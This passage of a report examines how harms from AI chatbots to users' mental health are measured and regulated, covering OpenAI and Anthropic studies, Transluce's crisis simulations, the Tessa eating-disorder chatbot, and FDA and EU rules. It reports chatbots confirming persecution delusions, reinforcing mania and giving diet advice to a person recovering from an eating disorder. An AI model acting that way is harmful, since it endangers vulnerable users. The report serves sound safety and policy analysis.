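OpenAI warned that its later estimates might not be comparable with these, because its definitions and methods would change. Its next major update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gives no new estimates of how many users are in trouble. It describes short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In tests that simulated high-risk situations across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not dependence or isolation. Most tests of AI in mental health have concentrated on emergencies, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

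Anthropic studied its own chatbot, Claude, in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The study analysed 1.5 million conversations and found that fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming an elaborate story of persecution. This rate is per conversation, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's rates per user. If every conversation carried a risk of one in 1,000, someone who had 100 conversations would have about a 10% chance of at least one such exchange. But the team usually couldn't see whether the user came to believe anything false.

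Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential for such distortion, or for users handing over personal judgements and decisions, became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, but the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so approval ratings are a poor way to monitor this kind of harm.

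Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a monitoring system that tracks only hours of use would miss much of what matters for wellbeing.

In the broadest outside test, from August 2026, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and invented users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the invented users were deliberately difficult cases, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations. Simulations also can't measure how many real people became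 ill. But the improvement is large, so harms recorded in 2024 may overstate the risk from current models.

### Tessa and the problem of changing versions

A trial's safety result applies only to the version that participants used. The chatbot Tessa, designed to help prevent eating disorders, shows how much a later change can matter. Its developers' paper, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describes a programme of an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images and healthy eating. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* reports that the programme reduced concerns about weight and shape in a six-month trial of women at high risk.

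The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, later offered Tessa to the public through a company called Cass. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass added a generative AI question-and-answer feature in 2022. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and received advice to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day and lose one to two pounds a week. NEDA took Tessa down within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots. Cass said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA said nobody had told it about the new feature.

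The trial could not have found this fault, because the feature didn't exist yet. But generative AI may not explain all of Tessa's problems. In October 2022 another specialist complained that Tessa was telling users to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Cass said this text was prewritten, and the psychologist who led Tessa's development denied that her team wrote it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never purely rule-based. It quotes an early exchange in which a user who hated their appearance and had no friends was told to keep recognising their "great qualities".

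Screenshots of the diet advice show that the organisation offering a chatbot may not know which version its users have. A trial report should therefore identify the exact version tested, and the company should publish a dated list of later changes to the model, its instructions and its safety filters. The screenshots can't establish how many people followed the advice or became ill.

Large companies could also test each update by giving it to a random half of users first. With about 1.2 million people per group, a company would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flagged users from 0.07% to 0.08% in a week. False positives would be less of a problem here because the same classifier would judge both groups, but they could still mislead if the new version's writing style set off the classifier more often. The comparison would end once everyone had the update, so it couldn't detect slow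 harms unless some users kept the old version for months. Phang and colleagues believe that people should know about and opt in to experiments on their emotional wellbeing. Requiring this would make such tests smaller and slower.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating a condition. In November 2025 it asked a committee of outside experts about a hypothetical generative chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records their advice. Before approval, they wanted trials with better comparisons than a waitlist, as few exclusions as possible, and outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as daily functioning. After approval, they wanted the maker to monitor for overuse and changes in the chatbot's behaviour,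 and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm.

The committee was more cautious about selling such a chatbot without a prescription. It wanted independent investigators to run trials "over a substantial duration of time", according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), but the summary doesn't specify how long. The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA. A year later the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the GAO, the US Congress's watchdog.

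The committee's chair said the meeting would not cover widely available general-purpose chatbots, although most emotional use seems to happen on them. At the public hearing, a patient advocate asked the FDA to regulate companion chatbots as medical devices. Another speaker argued that the line between wellness and medical products is unrealistic because a user's mild problem can quickly become a crisis. A psychologist at Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, replied in effect that existing rules already deal with the main risks and that stricter ones could keep useful support from people who can't get care. The speakers disagreed about whether regulation should depend on what a company claims or on what people do with its product.

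European rules also depend largely on the maker's claims. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, companies that sell software for a medical purpose must collect safety data after release and report serious incidents. Great Britain imposes similar duties and tightened them in June 2025. A chatbot offered purely as a friend falls outside both sets of rules.

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A death could count as one, but a user's gradual withdrawal from friends almost certainly wouldn't. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in crisis or that operators are better at detecting crises, and the count doesn't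 measure dependence.

### Privacy and control of the data

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. If they thought their words might end up in a health database, some would stop asking for help, probably starting with those who have the most to hide.

Strict privacy rules also make slow harms harder to find. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's beliefs were changing from month to month. As a compromise, the software in the ChatGPT study stored labels such as "seeking support" under an internal user number, without the conversation text, so the team could follow people over time. To link such labels to hospital records, researchers could ask for consent and do the analysis inside a secure system that releases only group totals. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the researchers should at least compare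 the two groups' overall levels of use.

Company control over monitoring is harder to deal with. A company decides what counts as emotional reliance, when to measure it and whether to publish the result. If it changes the definition, nobody can tell whether the problem shrank. One remedy is to keep a fixed set of conversations, with the users' consent, and run every new classifier on it. If the new classifier flags half as many of these conversations as the old one did, a halving of the published rate is not evidence that reliance fell.

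Giving outside researchers access would also help. At the FDA hearing, two speakers from MIT asked for interfaces that would let independent researchers test chatbots continually, and others called for a national registry and for independent bodies to monitor products after release. Some access is already possible. For its evaluation, Transluce received anonymised information about real mental health conversations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it published a dataset based on this information and a template of its legal agreements. But the companies gave this access voluntarily, and a company that expects bad results can refuse.

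One speaker at the hearing warned that regulators may not have the staff to do the monitoring themselves. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team proposed that developers test their own products continually while the FDA audits their methods. That would be cheaper, and developers can spot faults soonest. But it would also rely on developers to find their own failures, so an auditor would need to be able to rerun the analysis on the original data. Internal review has limits even at a large company. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group assigned to review millions of ChatGPT messages could not keep up with the disturbing ones.
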